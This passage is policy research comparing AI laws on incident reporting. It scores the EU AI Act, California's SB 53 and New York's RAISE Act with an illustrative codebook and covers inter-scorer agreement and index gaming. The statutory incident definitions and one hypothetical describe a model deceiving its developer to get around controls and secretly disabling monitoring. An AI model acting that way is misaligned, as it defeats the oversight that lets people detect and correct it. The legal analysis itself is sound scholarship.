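Of the 27 provisions on incident reporting, 19 state no consequence for failing to report. Three carry fines, all under EU law. Two in Brazil allow an authority to order corrections, and under one in India an online intermediary can lose its legal protection for content that others post. The remaining two, also Indian, separate reporting from punishment to encourage companies to come forward.

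Schwab and colleagues consider a reporting duty complete only if it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a period and a consequence. Article 55 of the AI Act is incomplete by this test because it requires reporting "without undue delay" rather than within a stated period. They go too far in arguing that a duty with no stated period has no point at which anyone can breach it. A company that waited a year to report would plainly have breached Article 55.

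The dataset also contains 127 prohibitions, and 56 percent of them do not specify how anyone would detect a breach. The share is highest among absolute bans, at 27 of 39. However, many absolute bans are in criminal statutes, which rely on the police and on complaints from victims, so someone may still be responsible for detection even if the ban does not specify a mechanism. Conditional bans in regulatory statutes more often come with a supervisor, since those statutes usually set up supervision for other purposes.

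Prohibitions that mention detection usually leave monitoring to the company itself or don't specify who should do it. Only about eight of the 127 name an outside monitor, such as a certification body or the police.

The researchers also recorded the powers of 144 public bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI. About half have enforcement powers, and most of those are older ministries and regulators that took on AI later. Only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two authorities in the UAE, and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill.

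Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's can act on its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit but cannot require companies to change them. The coding covers formal powers and leaves out the staff and budgets that Jackson and Roe measured.

Governments and agencies have so far made little use of their power to fill in details through binding rules. Only six of the 101 instruments are decrees, agency rules or similar texts made under a statute, and of these, only South Korea's decree was made under a general AI law.

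### Definitions in hard and soft law

The paper's main finding about precision is that hard-law instruments define general-purpose AI or a related class less often than other instruments do. Of the 20 hard-law instruments, 5 (25 percent) include such a definition, compared with 37 of the other 81 (46 percent). Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions define general-purpose AI most precisely "exactly where precision carries the least consequence". If the same were true of legal duties, it would suggest that lawmakers avoid exact wording when it would bind someone.

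The statistical evidence for this gap is fairly weak. If the 42 instruments with definitions were a random selection from the 101, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in eight. The paper's text also classifies one of the five, a resolution of the council that governs Brazil's courts, as hard law, while its reference list classifies it as soft law. Reclassifying it would widen the gap slightly, to 21 percent against 46 percent.

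A more serious problem is that these figures measure how often instruments contain a definition, not how exact the definitions are. Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold, and both put it in binding law, so the definitions that come closest to being rules are binding. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the company can try to rebut this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a serious enough risk.

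Many binding instruments may not need a definition of general-purpose AI. At least ten of the twenty are sectoral, covering subjects such as elections, online safety and crime. A criminal law against sexual deepfakes has to describe the images and the forbidden conduct, but it doesn't have to define the model that made them. The EU's 2026 amendment is also not among the five instruments with a definition, but the Act it amends contains one.

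A definition also settles only which models a law covers, not what their developers must do. The AI Act would get the top score for defining general-purpose AI, but how quickly developers must report under its rules for these models still depends on what counts as "undue" delay.

Deadlines are a more direct test of precision, and they give the opposite result. The paper identifies five binding duties to report incidents, and three of them set a deadline in hours or days. Only three of the other 22 reporting provisions, nearly all of them non-binding, set one. These numbers are small, and two of the three binding duties with deadlines share a timetable because the EU's amendment carried it over from the original Act. Still, they don't support the idea that lawmakers write more vaguely when a provision is binding.

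Schwab and colleagues also counted how many of six features each jurisdiction's definitions mention, including large scale, the ability to perform many tasks and training on unlabelled data. The EU's definitions mention all six, Australia's mention five, and Canada's, Nigeria's and Taiwan's mention none. The researchers acknowledge that the EU scores highest partly because they based the list in part on its AI Act.

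The number of features in a definition is a doubtful measure of its precision. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan define generative AI by what it produces, and it is easier to check whether a program generates images than whether it "displays significant generality", as the AI Act's definition requires.

### An archive and a taxonomy

Other projects cover more laws or more aspects of them, usually in less depth. AGORA is an online archive of AI laws and policies run by researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe how annotators read each document and decide which of 77 codes apply. The codes record the risks and harms a document addresses, the strategies it uses, its incentives for compliance and the sectors it applies to. At its launch in July 2024, the archive had 168 fully annotated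 documents, of which 140 were US federal laws and regulations or parts of them. It has since added more documents.

The AGORA team tested inter-coder agreement by having two separate pairs of annotators code the same 21 documents. Agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.43 to 1 for individual codes. A score of 0.43 would result if the pairs agreed on 15 of the 21 documents and applied the code about half the time. Anyone using a single code should therefore check its reliability.

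Yes-or-no codes make this agreement easier to reach, but they leave out most of the information needed to score strictness. The evaluation code applies to a document "requiring, encouraging, etc." the testing of AI systems, so a statute that compels testing and a strategy that recommends it are coded the same way. The incentive codes record that a law contains a fine, but not whether the maximum is $1,000 or €15 million. In the 2024 version, the codes also applied to whole documents, so a user could not tell whether the fine was for failing to test or for something else.

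*Comparing Apples to Oranges* compares only five jurisdictions but looks more closely at enforcement. It uses eleven metrics, including adoption status, enforcement, sanctions, stakeholder consultation and the maturity of a jurisdiction's other digital laws. It classifies the Chinese and American texts as focused on particular technologies, such as generative AI, and the EU, Canadian and Brazilian texts as covering both technologies and their uses.

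The researchers selected only features that coders could assess "without excessive discretion". This may be why none of the eleven metrics measures precision, since judging how exact a clause is takes much discretion. The choice is reasonable for a chart meant to help the public follow AI law, but two laws with the same enforcement body and maximum fine could look alike in it even if one sets reporting deadlines in hours and the other asks for reports in good time.

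### An advocacy group's scorecard

Some scorecards measure how closely a bill matches what their authors want. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, published Williams's *AI Legislation Scorecard* in June 2024 for judging state and federal bills. Its ten headings include definitions, discrimination, audits, individual rights and enforcement.

The criteria under the enforcement heading are unusually thorough. They cover whether affected people can sue and obtain damages, and whether an authority can investigate, order changes and force a company to delete an algorithm built with unauthorised data. They also include money and staff for enforcement, which most comparisons of legal texts ignore, and limit cure periods to violations that companies discover through their own testing.

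The Texas Act on AI would score badly under EPIC's criteria for not allowing private lawsuits and for its cure period, which gives violators time to fix a violation before they are penalized. It would also lose credit for banning only intentional discrimination, because EPIC wants bills to cover discriminatory effects too. It would get credit for letting the attorney general investigate.

Someone who prefers a single public enforcer could reverse the scorecard's mark for private lawsuits without misreading the Act. The scorecard also has no point values, so two users who agreed about every provision could disagree about which of two bills was stronger. It is more useful as a checklist of what to look for in a bill than as a measure of how strict a law is.

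### Scoring countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and researchers at Chinese institutions wrote the report with contributions from outside experts. The report's sample shares thirteen countries with that of Schwab and colleagues but also includes the United States and China.

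The assessment begins with 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a statutory duty to report AI incidents. The answers place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. The report does not combine the tiers into a total or a ranking. One indicator covers laws, policies and ethical rules.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A general AI law in force, binding duties for general-purpose or similar models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical principles, and a penalty, ban or other decision concerning a specific AI product |
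| A | At least one AI law, rule or bill, and an investigation, regulatory meeting or decision concerning a specific AI product |
| B | At least one AI law, rule or bill |
| C | A national strategy and ethical principles |
| D | Less than this |

The tiers combine the text of the law with the enforcement record, which can produce odd results. A country with a comprehensive, binding AI statute gets a B if no authority has yet opened a case. But the criteria count bills as well as statutes and accept action by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities, so a country with only a bill before parliament gets an A if its privacy regulator has investigated a chatbot under an older law.

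More than half of the 24 countries are in the top two tiers for laws, policies and ethical rules. The share falls to about a quarter for incident reporting and a fifth for controls on deployment. Schwab and colleagues also found that incident reporting was the area where jurisdictions most often had no rule.

To reach the top two tiers for deployment controls, a country's authorities must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A low share of countries in these tiers could therefore mean that few have the power to do this, or that few have used it.

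Including enforcement gives a fuller picture of a country than its statutes alone, but it makes the tiers unsuitable for testing whether better laws lead to more enforcement, because a country with more enforcement would automatically score higher for its laws. To test this, a researcher would need to separate the yes-or-no answers about legal texts from those about what regulators did.

### What each comparison records

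None of these five comparisons has a general measure of precision, and none calculates how much discretion a regulator has left after accounting for the limits on its powers.

| Comparison | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Enforceability | Enforcement record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab and colleagues | Yes, with legal form and wording coded separately | Partly, through definitions, thresholds and deadlines | Partly, through the mandates and powers of public bodies | Yes, through detection, consequences and powers | No |
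| Arnold and colleagues (AGORA) | No, since one code can cover both requiring and encouraging | No | Partly, through the creation of institutions | Partly, through the presence of incentives such as fines | No |
| *Comparing Apples to Oranges* | Partly, through adoption status and a focus on binding texts | No separate metric | No separate metric | Yes, through enforcement and sanctions | No separate metric |
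| Williams (EPIC) | Partly, through the duties and bans that EPIC wants | Partly, through a few exact requirements | Partly, through rule-making powers | Yes, including lawsuits, cure periods and funding | No |
| World Internet Conference | Partly, though bills can count as well as laws | No | Partly, through regulators' statutory powers | Yes, through reporting, audit and suspension rules | Partly, mixed with scores for legal texts |

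## How would four duties to report AI incidents score, and would two scorers agree?

None of the five comparisons grades how exact a duty is, but a few similar provisions are enough to try such grading. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each require developers of advanced models to report serious incidents to a public body. The fourth case, South Korea's AI Basic Act, has no equivalent, and its closest provision is a different kind of duty.

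### What the laws require

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| What they must report | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident" |
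| Deadline | "without undue delay" | "within 15 days of discovering" the incident | "within seventy-two hours" of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None stated separately | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
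| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers only |

The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendment did not change the wording of the European duty. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the Californian wording, and the New York State Senate publishes the amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

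In the two states, the computing threshold determines whether a model is a "frontier" model. In Europe, the threshold only creates a presumption, which the provider can contest, and *Article 51* also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations would probably have to report incidents in Europe but not in either state, though that may change because the Commission is reviewing the European threshold.

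The incidents differ even more. A serious incident under the AI Act is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

California and New York share a definition, almost word for word, that also has four parts:

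- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

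A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

Suppose a chatbot built on an advanced model gives a user dangerous medical advice, and he dies. This is a serious incident in Europe, but probably not reportable in California or New York, because nobody lost control of the model and the risk was not catastrophic. Now suppose a model secretly disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary work, and engineers stop it before it causes damage. The two states may require a report, while the European definition requires one of the four outcomes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI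 Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who also found that the Californian and European harm categories diverge. They noted gaps too, such as having no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

Schwab and colleagues found that incident reporting in South Korea appears only in voluntary guidelines. The nearest duty in the AI Basic Act is to assess and manage risks. Assessing a risk before anything happens differs from telling the government about harm afterwards, so South Korea should be recorded as having no duty to report incidents.

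### The deadline in the voluntary code

Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for incident reports, and the exact deadlines are only in the Code of Practice. The drafters could have included a limit like the one in Article 52, which requires providers to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" that a model meets the systemic-risk condition.

The code gives its signatories 2 to 15 days to report an incident, depending on how severe it is. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. ALLAI notes that the 15-day limit also covers violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment. This limit runs from the day the company becomes aware of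 its model's involvement.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows neither the code nor a European technical standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The code therefore influences what counts as undue delay, but it does not bind companies that have not signed it. Article 55 sets no fixed deadline and the code sets several, so whether a scorer finds a deadline depends on whether they count the code.

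### A codebook

The codebook below adapts the three dimensions of the 2000 scheme to reporting duties and adds enforceability.

| Score | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No duty or recommendation | The text fixes none of the three elements | No public body has a role | No authority can act on a failure to report |
| 1 | An official recommendation or voluntary commitment | It fixes one | A body only receives or reviews reports | An authority can act, but there is no penalty |
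| 2 | A binding duty to try, or one with a broad exception | It fixes two | A body may change part of the duty or accept other rules in its place | There is a penalty, but some covered developers escape it, or the authority depends on developers to report themselves |
| 3 | A binding duty to report | It fixes all three | A body may decide what the duty requires | Every covered developer faces a penalty, and the authority has another way to learn of incidents |

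The three elements of precision are who must report, which events they must report, and when. The legal text fixes an element if it uses a number, a date or a closed list to define it.

Scorers also need rules for cases the table does not cover. They score the law as enacted, even if it has not yet taken effect, and record its status separately. They check other parts of the law for definitions and penalties that apply to the reporting duty, but for delegation they count only powers over the duty itself. If a law has no reporting duty, there is nothing to rate as vague or exact, so they write "none" rather than four zeros.

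### The scores

These scores are an illustration made for this reference, and no institution has published or endorsed them.

| Duty | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Enforceability | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, the Act alone | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.50 | 1 |
| EU, the Act with the code | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |
| California | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 2 |
| New York | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 2 |
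| South Korea | None | None | None | None | – | – |

*Obligation* is easy to score. All three statutes use "shall", and none excuses a developer who tried to comply but failed. Another provision of SB 53 is a good example of a 1, because under it developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving less advanced models.

On *precision*, the Act without the code gets one point, for its closed list of outcomes. Its computing threshold only creates a presumption, so it doesn't settle who must report, and the Act sets no fixed deadline. The code adds a point for its deadline. California and New York get all three points because they specify who must report, which outcomes count and the deadline. New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but it gets no extra point because a shorter deadline is stricter, not more precise.

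The AI Act scores highest on *delegation* because the Commission judges whether a provider outside the code has complied adequately. The two states give their offices less power over the duty. Each office may adopt regulations that accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York's Act also has a separate section on rule-making authority, and a scorer who counted general powers might give it a 3.

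The *enforceability* of the two state laws depends partly on the word "large". Both require every "frontier developer" to report incidents but penalise only a "large" one, meaning a company whose annual revenue, with its affiliates, was over $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with revenue of $400 million that trains a sufficiently large model must report incidents, but neither law sets a penalty if it doesn't. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine any provider of a general-purpose model that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently.

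All three laws provide some way to learn about incidents that a developer hides. The Commission can request information and access to models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California and New York must let members of the public report incidents, and California already has an online portal for this, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California also protects whistleblowers, while New York's Act does not. New York charges large developers for the cost of running its office, but neither difference changes a score.

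The size of the penalty doesn't affect the score either. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of about $300 million in the EU and $1 million in California, but the EU's extra point comes from the number of developers that the penalty covers.

The row for the Act with the code needs particular caution because it combines the Act's legal force with the code's exactness. Article 55 does not oblige a company to report within two days, so a scorer might reduce obligation from 3 to 1. Adding the more exact text would then lower the EU's average to 2.25, below that of the Act alone, even though signatories still have every duty in the Act. Scoring the Act and the code separately is safer and lets readers decide how much weight to give a voluntary deadline.

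### Changing the weights

On a simple average, the AI Act by itself ties with the two state laws, but only because that average weights the four dimensions equally.

| Method | EU, the Act alone | EU, the Act with the code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Precision counts double | 2.20 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Enforceability counts double | 2.60 | 2.80 | 2.40 |
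| Delegation left out | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The Act alone ranks above the states once, below them three times and level with them once. Leaving delegation out is reasonable, because giving officials more say over what a law requires probably does not make it stricter. Giving enforceability more weight is also reasonable, because an exact deadline matters little if a developer can ignore it. These two choices lead to opposite rankings.

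The effect of any set of weights is easy to work out. Compared with either state, the Act alone is two points lower on precision and one point higher on both delegation and enforceability. If w stands for the weight of each dimension, the difference in their totals is:

EU − California = w(delegation) + w(enforceability) − 2 × w(precision)

Europe has the highest score if the combined weight of delegation and enforceability is more than twice the weight of precision. Obligation does not affect the ranking because all three laws have the same score for it.

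A ranking holds under every set of weights only if one law scores at least as high as the other on every dimension. Two comparisons here meet that condition. California and New York always tie, and the Act with the code never scores below the Act alone. California and New York tie partly because the codebook gives no credit for a shorter deadline or a larger penalty. If a scorer lowered obligation because the code is voluntary, the Act with the code would score below the Act alone under some weights.

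How Europe ranks against the two states depends on the weights, on whether the code counts, and on a single disputed mark. If a scorer decided that the presumption at 10²⁵ operations was definite enough to settle who must report, the Act alone would get 2 for precision and its average would rise to 2.75, the same as if the scorer had counted the code.

### Measuring agreement

That disputed mark shows why at least two people should score the same provisions without consulting each other. The share of identical marks is the obvious way to measure their agreement, but it is too generous, because two people who marked at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

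κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of identical marks, and p_e is the share expected by chance, which depends on how often each scorer uses each mark. Kappa is 1 if the scorers always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two scorers rate the precision of ten reporting provisions. The marks are invented.

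| Provision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scorer B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

They agree on seven of the ten, so p_o is 0.70. Scorer A gives a 3 to 40 percent of the provisions and scorer B to 30 percent, so by chance both would give a 3 to 0.40 × 0.30 = 12 percent. The same calculation gives 9 percent for a mark of 2, 4 percent for a 1 and 2 percent for a 0. Adding these together makes p_e 0.27, and:

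κ = (0.70 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.59

Simple kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. On an ordered scale, however, a 3 against a 2 is a much smaller disagreement than a 3 against a 0. Weighted kappa takes account of the distance:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed gap / average gap expected by chance)

A and B differ by one point on three of the ten provisions, so their average gap is 0.3. Pairing each of A's ten marks with each of B's gives 100 pairs with an average gap of 1.18, which is the gap expected by chance. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.3/1.18 = 0.75.

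Suppose scorer B had given provision 4 a 0 and provision 9 a 2. The scorers would still agree on seven provisions, and B would have used each mark as often as before, so simple kappa would stay at 0.59. But one disagreement would grow to three points, the average gap would rise to 0.5, and weighted kappa would fall to 0.58. Some researchers square the gaps, which penalises large disagreements more, so researchers should state which version they used when they publish a weighted kappa.

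Ten provisions are too few to measure agreement precisely. A rough 95 percent range for the simple kappa of 0.59 runs from about 0.2 to nearly 1. With 100 provisions and the same pattern of marks, the range would be about 0.47 to 0.71. Three statutes are too few for any useful estimate, so a team would first have to test its codebook on a much larger set of reporting duties.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every provision gets the same mark, as happened with obligation. Suppose each scorer gives a 3 to 19 of 20 provisions and a 2 to the remaining one, but they choose different provisions for the 2. They agree on 18 of 20, or 90 percent, but the agreement expected by chance is 90.5 percent, so kappa is slightly below zero. If both gave every provision a 3, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. Researchers should therefore publish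 the raw marks, or at least the percentage agreement, alongside kappa.

### Words that would divide scorers

Two scorers can agree on how to score a vague term. Lawyers could dispute whether a particular delay was "undue", but two scorers would probably agree that "undue delay" sets no fixed deadline. They are more likely to disagree about wording that falls between two levels of the codebook.

- **"Presumed"**, in the EU's computing threshold, attaches a number to a test that the number does not settle. One scorer may see a fixed threshold and another an open standard.
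- **"Indirectly"**, in the EU's definition of a serious incident, makes a closed list much less closed. It could cover harm from a product that another company built on the model. The definition also refers to an AI "system", while the reporting duty falls on the provider of a "model", so a scorer has to decide how the two fit together.
- **"Discovering"**, in SB 53, starts the 15 days, but the law does not define it.
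- **"Or"**, in New York's deadline, joins two starting points without stating whether the earlier one controls.
- **"Large"**, in both states' penalty clauses, is easy to overlook. A scorer who missed it would give California and New York a 3 for enforceability instead of a 2.

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose engineers have enough facts on 3 March for a reasonable belief that their model caused a critical safety incident, and they confirm it on 20 March. If the period starts with the reasonable belief, the report is due on 6 March in New York and 18 March in California. If it starts with confirmation, the report is due on 23 March and 4 April. Although each state sets an exact period, its deadline could fall on either of two dates 17 days apart. A strict scorer could refuse both states the point for timing for that reason.

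SB 53 can also mislead scorers because it defines "critical safety incident" twice. Under the definition that applies to reporting, a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition for whistleblowers also includes theft that leads to property damage or loss. Two scorers could therefore quote the law accurately but disagree about which thefts a developer must report.

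Scorers usually discuss their disagreements, add a rule to the codebook and then test it on new provisions. Reusing the old provisions would exaggerate the improvement in agreement, since the scorers would already know the answers. Here, a rule that a rebuttable presumption never fixes an element would settle the dispute over the European threshold.

### What agreement leaves open

High agreement shows that people can apply a codebook consistently, but the codebook may still not measure what it is supposed to. Suppose the rule for precision gave one point for every number in a provision. Two careful scorers would agree almost perfectly, but a duty to report "within 3,650 days" would score as well as one to report within 72 hours, and citing more numbered articles would raise a provision's score.

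Testing whether the precision scores are valid requires evidence from outside the codebook. Researchers could give lawyers a set of imaginary incidents and ask whether each must be reported and by what date. If the scores are valid, the lawyers should disagree less about California's duty than about the EU's, though the March example suggests they might still disagree about California's quite often.

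Scorers sometimes agree only because someone else has already chosen the texts they score. If a researcher gives both scorers the text of Article 55, they may agree that its deadline is open. If they searched for the relevant texts themselves, one might include the Code of Practice and the other might leave it out. The search records that Prabhakar and colleagues require would at least show where that difference began. A full reliability test would have each scorer search independently.

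The search can also turn up the wrong duty. Article 73 of the AI Act contains another incident-reporting duty, which applies to high-risk AI systems, according to draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025). A scorer who took a deadline from Article 73 would make Article 55 look more exact than it is.

Translation has a similar effect, because scorers who use the same translation share its errors. If an English version of a Korean statute rendered a mandatory verb as "may", two English-speaking scorers would agree on the wrong mark. Even a good translation can change how exact a phrase seems. German versions of EU laws commonly render "without undue delay" as *unverzüglich*, which Germany's Civil Code defines as without culpable hesitation. A German lawyer may therefore find the phrase more definite than an English reader would, although terms in EU law have their own meaning, independent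 of national law. At least one scorer should work from the original language, and the team should compare the scores before resolving any differences.

### Drafting to please an index

Publishing a ranking can also lead lawmakers to revise laws to raise their scores, and the codebook above would be easy to exploit. The EU could replace "without undue delay" with "within 365 days" and gain a point for precision, although developers could then wait almost a year to report. California could raise its enforceability score to 3 by introducing a one-dollar penalty for smaller developers.

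The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is the best-known warning. It began in 2003 and eventually ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The Bank asked local lawyers and other experts about standard cases, such as the number of procedures and days needed to register a company in the country's largest business city. Using standard cases made countries easier to compare, but it also showed governments exactly which rules to change to rank higher. In 2012, President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Russia reached 28th in the last edition.

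Some of these reforms probably saved companies time, so a government that works towards an index is not necessarily cheating. But the report's estimates, which were based on official rules, were a poor guide to what companies experienced. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the estimates with surveys in which managers stated how long they had waited, for instance for a construction permit.

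The people who produced the ranking came under pressure too. The Bank suspended the report in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and discontinued it in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that staff had altered China's figures for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior management. China ranked 78th, and would have ranked 85th without the changes. Agreement between scorers would not have prevented this, because staff altered the figures after the scoring.

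An AI index could reduce these risks by publishing every mark with the wording it is based on, reporting the dimensions separately, and keeping governments and developers out of the scoring. It could also compare its scores with what happens under each law. California must publish anonymised information every year from January 2027 about the incidents its office has reviewed, and New York must do the same from January 2028. Those reports will be hard to interpret, because a low count could mean that incidents are rare or that developers are not reporting them.

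## Does vague wording predict weak compliance?

Vague wording was associated with weaker compliance in one set of European laws. Loosely worded parts of a UN resolution influenced governments about as little as if the drafters had left them out. Nursing-home inspectors, however, applied a few broad standards more consistently than hundreds of specific rules. This evidence is only indirect for AI laws, since it all comes from other areas and none of it measures how often regulators act against companies.

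### Why vagueness might weaken a law

A company may break a vague law it wants to obey because it can't tell what the law requires. Vague wording also lets a company that would rather not comply choose a reading that suits it and that its lawyers can defend. A regulator that brings a case against such a company might lose, which would use up money and staff time and could produce a court ruling that narrows the duty for everybody. A cautious regulator may therefore pursue only extreme cases.

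This reasoning has official support in the United States. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, generally favours precision. It has urged agencies from the securities regulator to the parole commission to put their policies into rules.

Vague wording can weaken compliance because people are honestly confused about what the law requires or because they interpret it in their own interest. If confusion is the main problem, vagueness should reduce compliance even among people who support the law. The effect should be largest among those with the most to lose from complying if the main problem is self-interest.

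### What exact rules cost

A company can see from an exact rule how to avoid it. A developer could stop training just short of the computing threshold in California's and New York's laws and avoid their duties, even if its model is as dangerous as those they cover. Exact rules also become outdated if training methods improve. Models below the threshold may become as capable as those above it are now, and the legislature or a regulator has to notice this and change the threshold.

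Lawmakers who make a rule more exact have to give up some ease of use or some fit with the rule's aim. For example, the American rule that makes airline pilots retire at a fixed age is easy to understand and takes seconds to apply, but it grounds some healthy pilots and lets some unfit younger ones fly. A ban on flying when a pilot poses "an unreasonable risk" would fit the aim much better, but pilots and airlines would argue about what it means. A long table of medical conditions and test results could be both clear and well matched to the aim, but only a specialist could use it. The best level of precision therefore depends on which loss matters less.

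The choice between a rule and a standard also depends on how often people will use the law. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule usually costs more to write, because the lawmaker has to work out its content in advance. A standard usually costs more to apply, because companies need advice on what it means and courts have to settle it afterwards. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $10,000 each time. The rule is cheaper overall if it is applied more than 100 times. On this reasoning, a law on hiring software that thousands of employers use should contain exact rules, while a law on rare and varied disasters may do better with a standard.

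Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice of how much detail to include. A lawmaker can write a detailed rule, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard, as critics often do, doesn't show that rules fit badly.

### When uncertainty makes companies too careful

Companies that are unsure what a law requires may do more than it requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed mathematically that uncertainty can lead a company to comply too much or too little.

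Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing of AI models, and six weeks of testing is best for society. Each week costs the company $100,000, and the penalty for inadequate testing is $1 million. The table gives the company's total expected cost in thousands of dollars, with the chance of a penalty in brackets. The figures are invented.

| Weeks of testing | Exact rule of six weeks | Mildly vague duty | Very vague duty |
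|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | **650** (65%) |
| 2 | 1,200 (100%) | 1,200 (100%) | 800 (60%) |
| 4 | 1,400 (100%) | 1,300 (90%) | 950 (55%) |
| 6 | **600** (0%) | 1,100 (50%) | 1,100 (50%) |
| 8 | 800 (0%) | **900** (10%) | 1,250 (45%) |
| 10 | 1,000 (0%) | 1,000 (0%) | 1,400 (40%) |

The cheapest choice for a company is to test for six weeks under the exact rule, eight weeks under the mildly vague duty, and not at all under the very vague duty. A company that tests for six weeks has a 50 percent chance of a penalty under either vague duty, but the benefit of further testing differs. Going from six weeks to eight costs $200,000 and lowers the expected penalty by $400,000 under the mildly vague duty, but by only $50,000 under the very vague one, where the outcome is nearly random.

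Calfee and Craswell's model is more general, because the penalty rises with the harm done. They write x for the amount of risk a company takes, L(x) for the expected harm to others, and F(x) for the chance that a court holds the company liable. At the socially best level of risk, x\*, a company gains by taking more risk if this expression is positive, and by taking less if it is negative:

[1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) × L(x\*)

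L′ is the increase in harm, and F′ the increase in the chance of liability, when the company takes slightly more risk. The term before the minus sign is the extra harm the company expects not to pay for. The term after it is the cost of a higher chance of being held liable.

The design of the penalty can therefore matter as much as the wording. If a company pays only for the harm beyond what a lawful company would have caused, a slight breach costs it almost nothing. The term after the minus sign then disappears, and uncertainty can only weaken compliance. A cure period like the one in Texas probably also pushes toward weaker compliance, while dislike of risk makes companies more careful.

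How a regulator enforces a law also matters. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Baker and Raskolnikov's summary of their own research, concludes that legal uncertainty harms companies when larger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement. Companies could therefore respond quite differently to two laws with the same wording and the same vagueness score, so theory alone doesn't settle whether they obey vague laws less.

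### Politics can produce both vagueness and non-compliance

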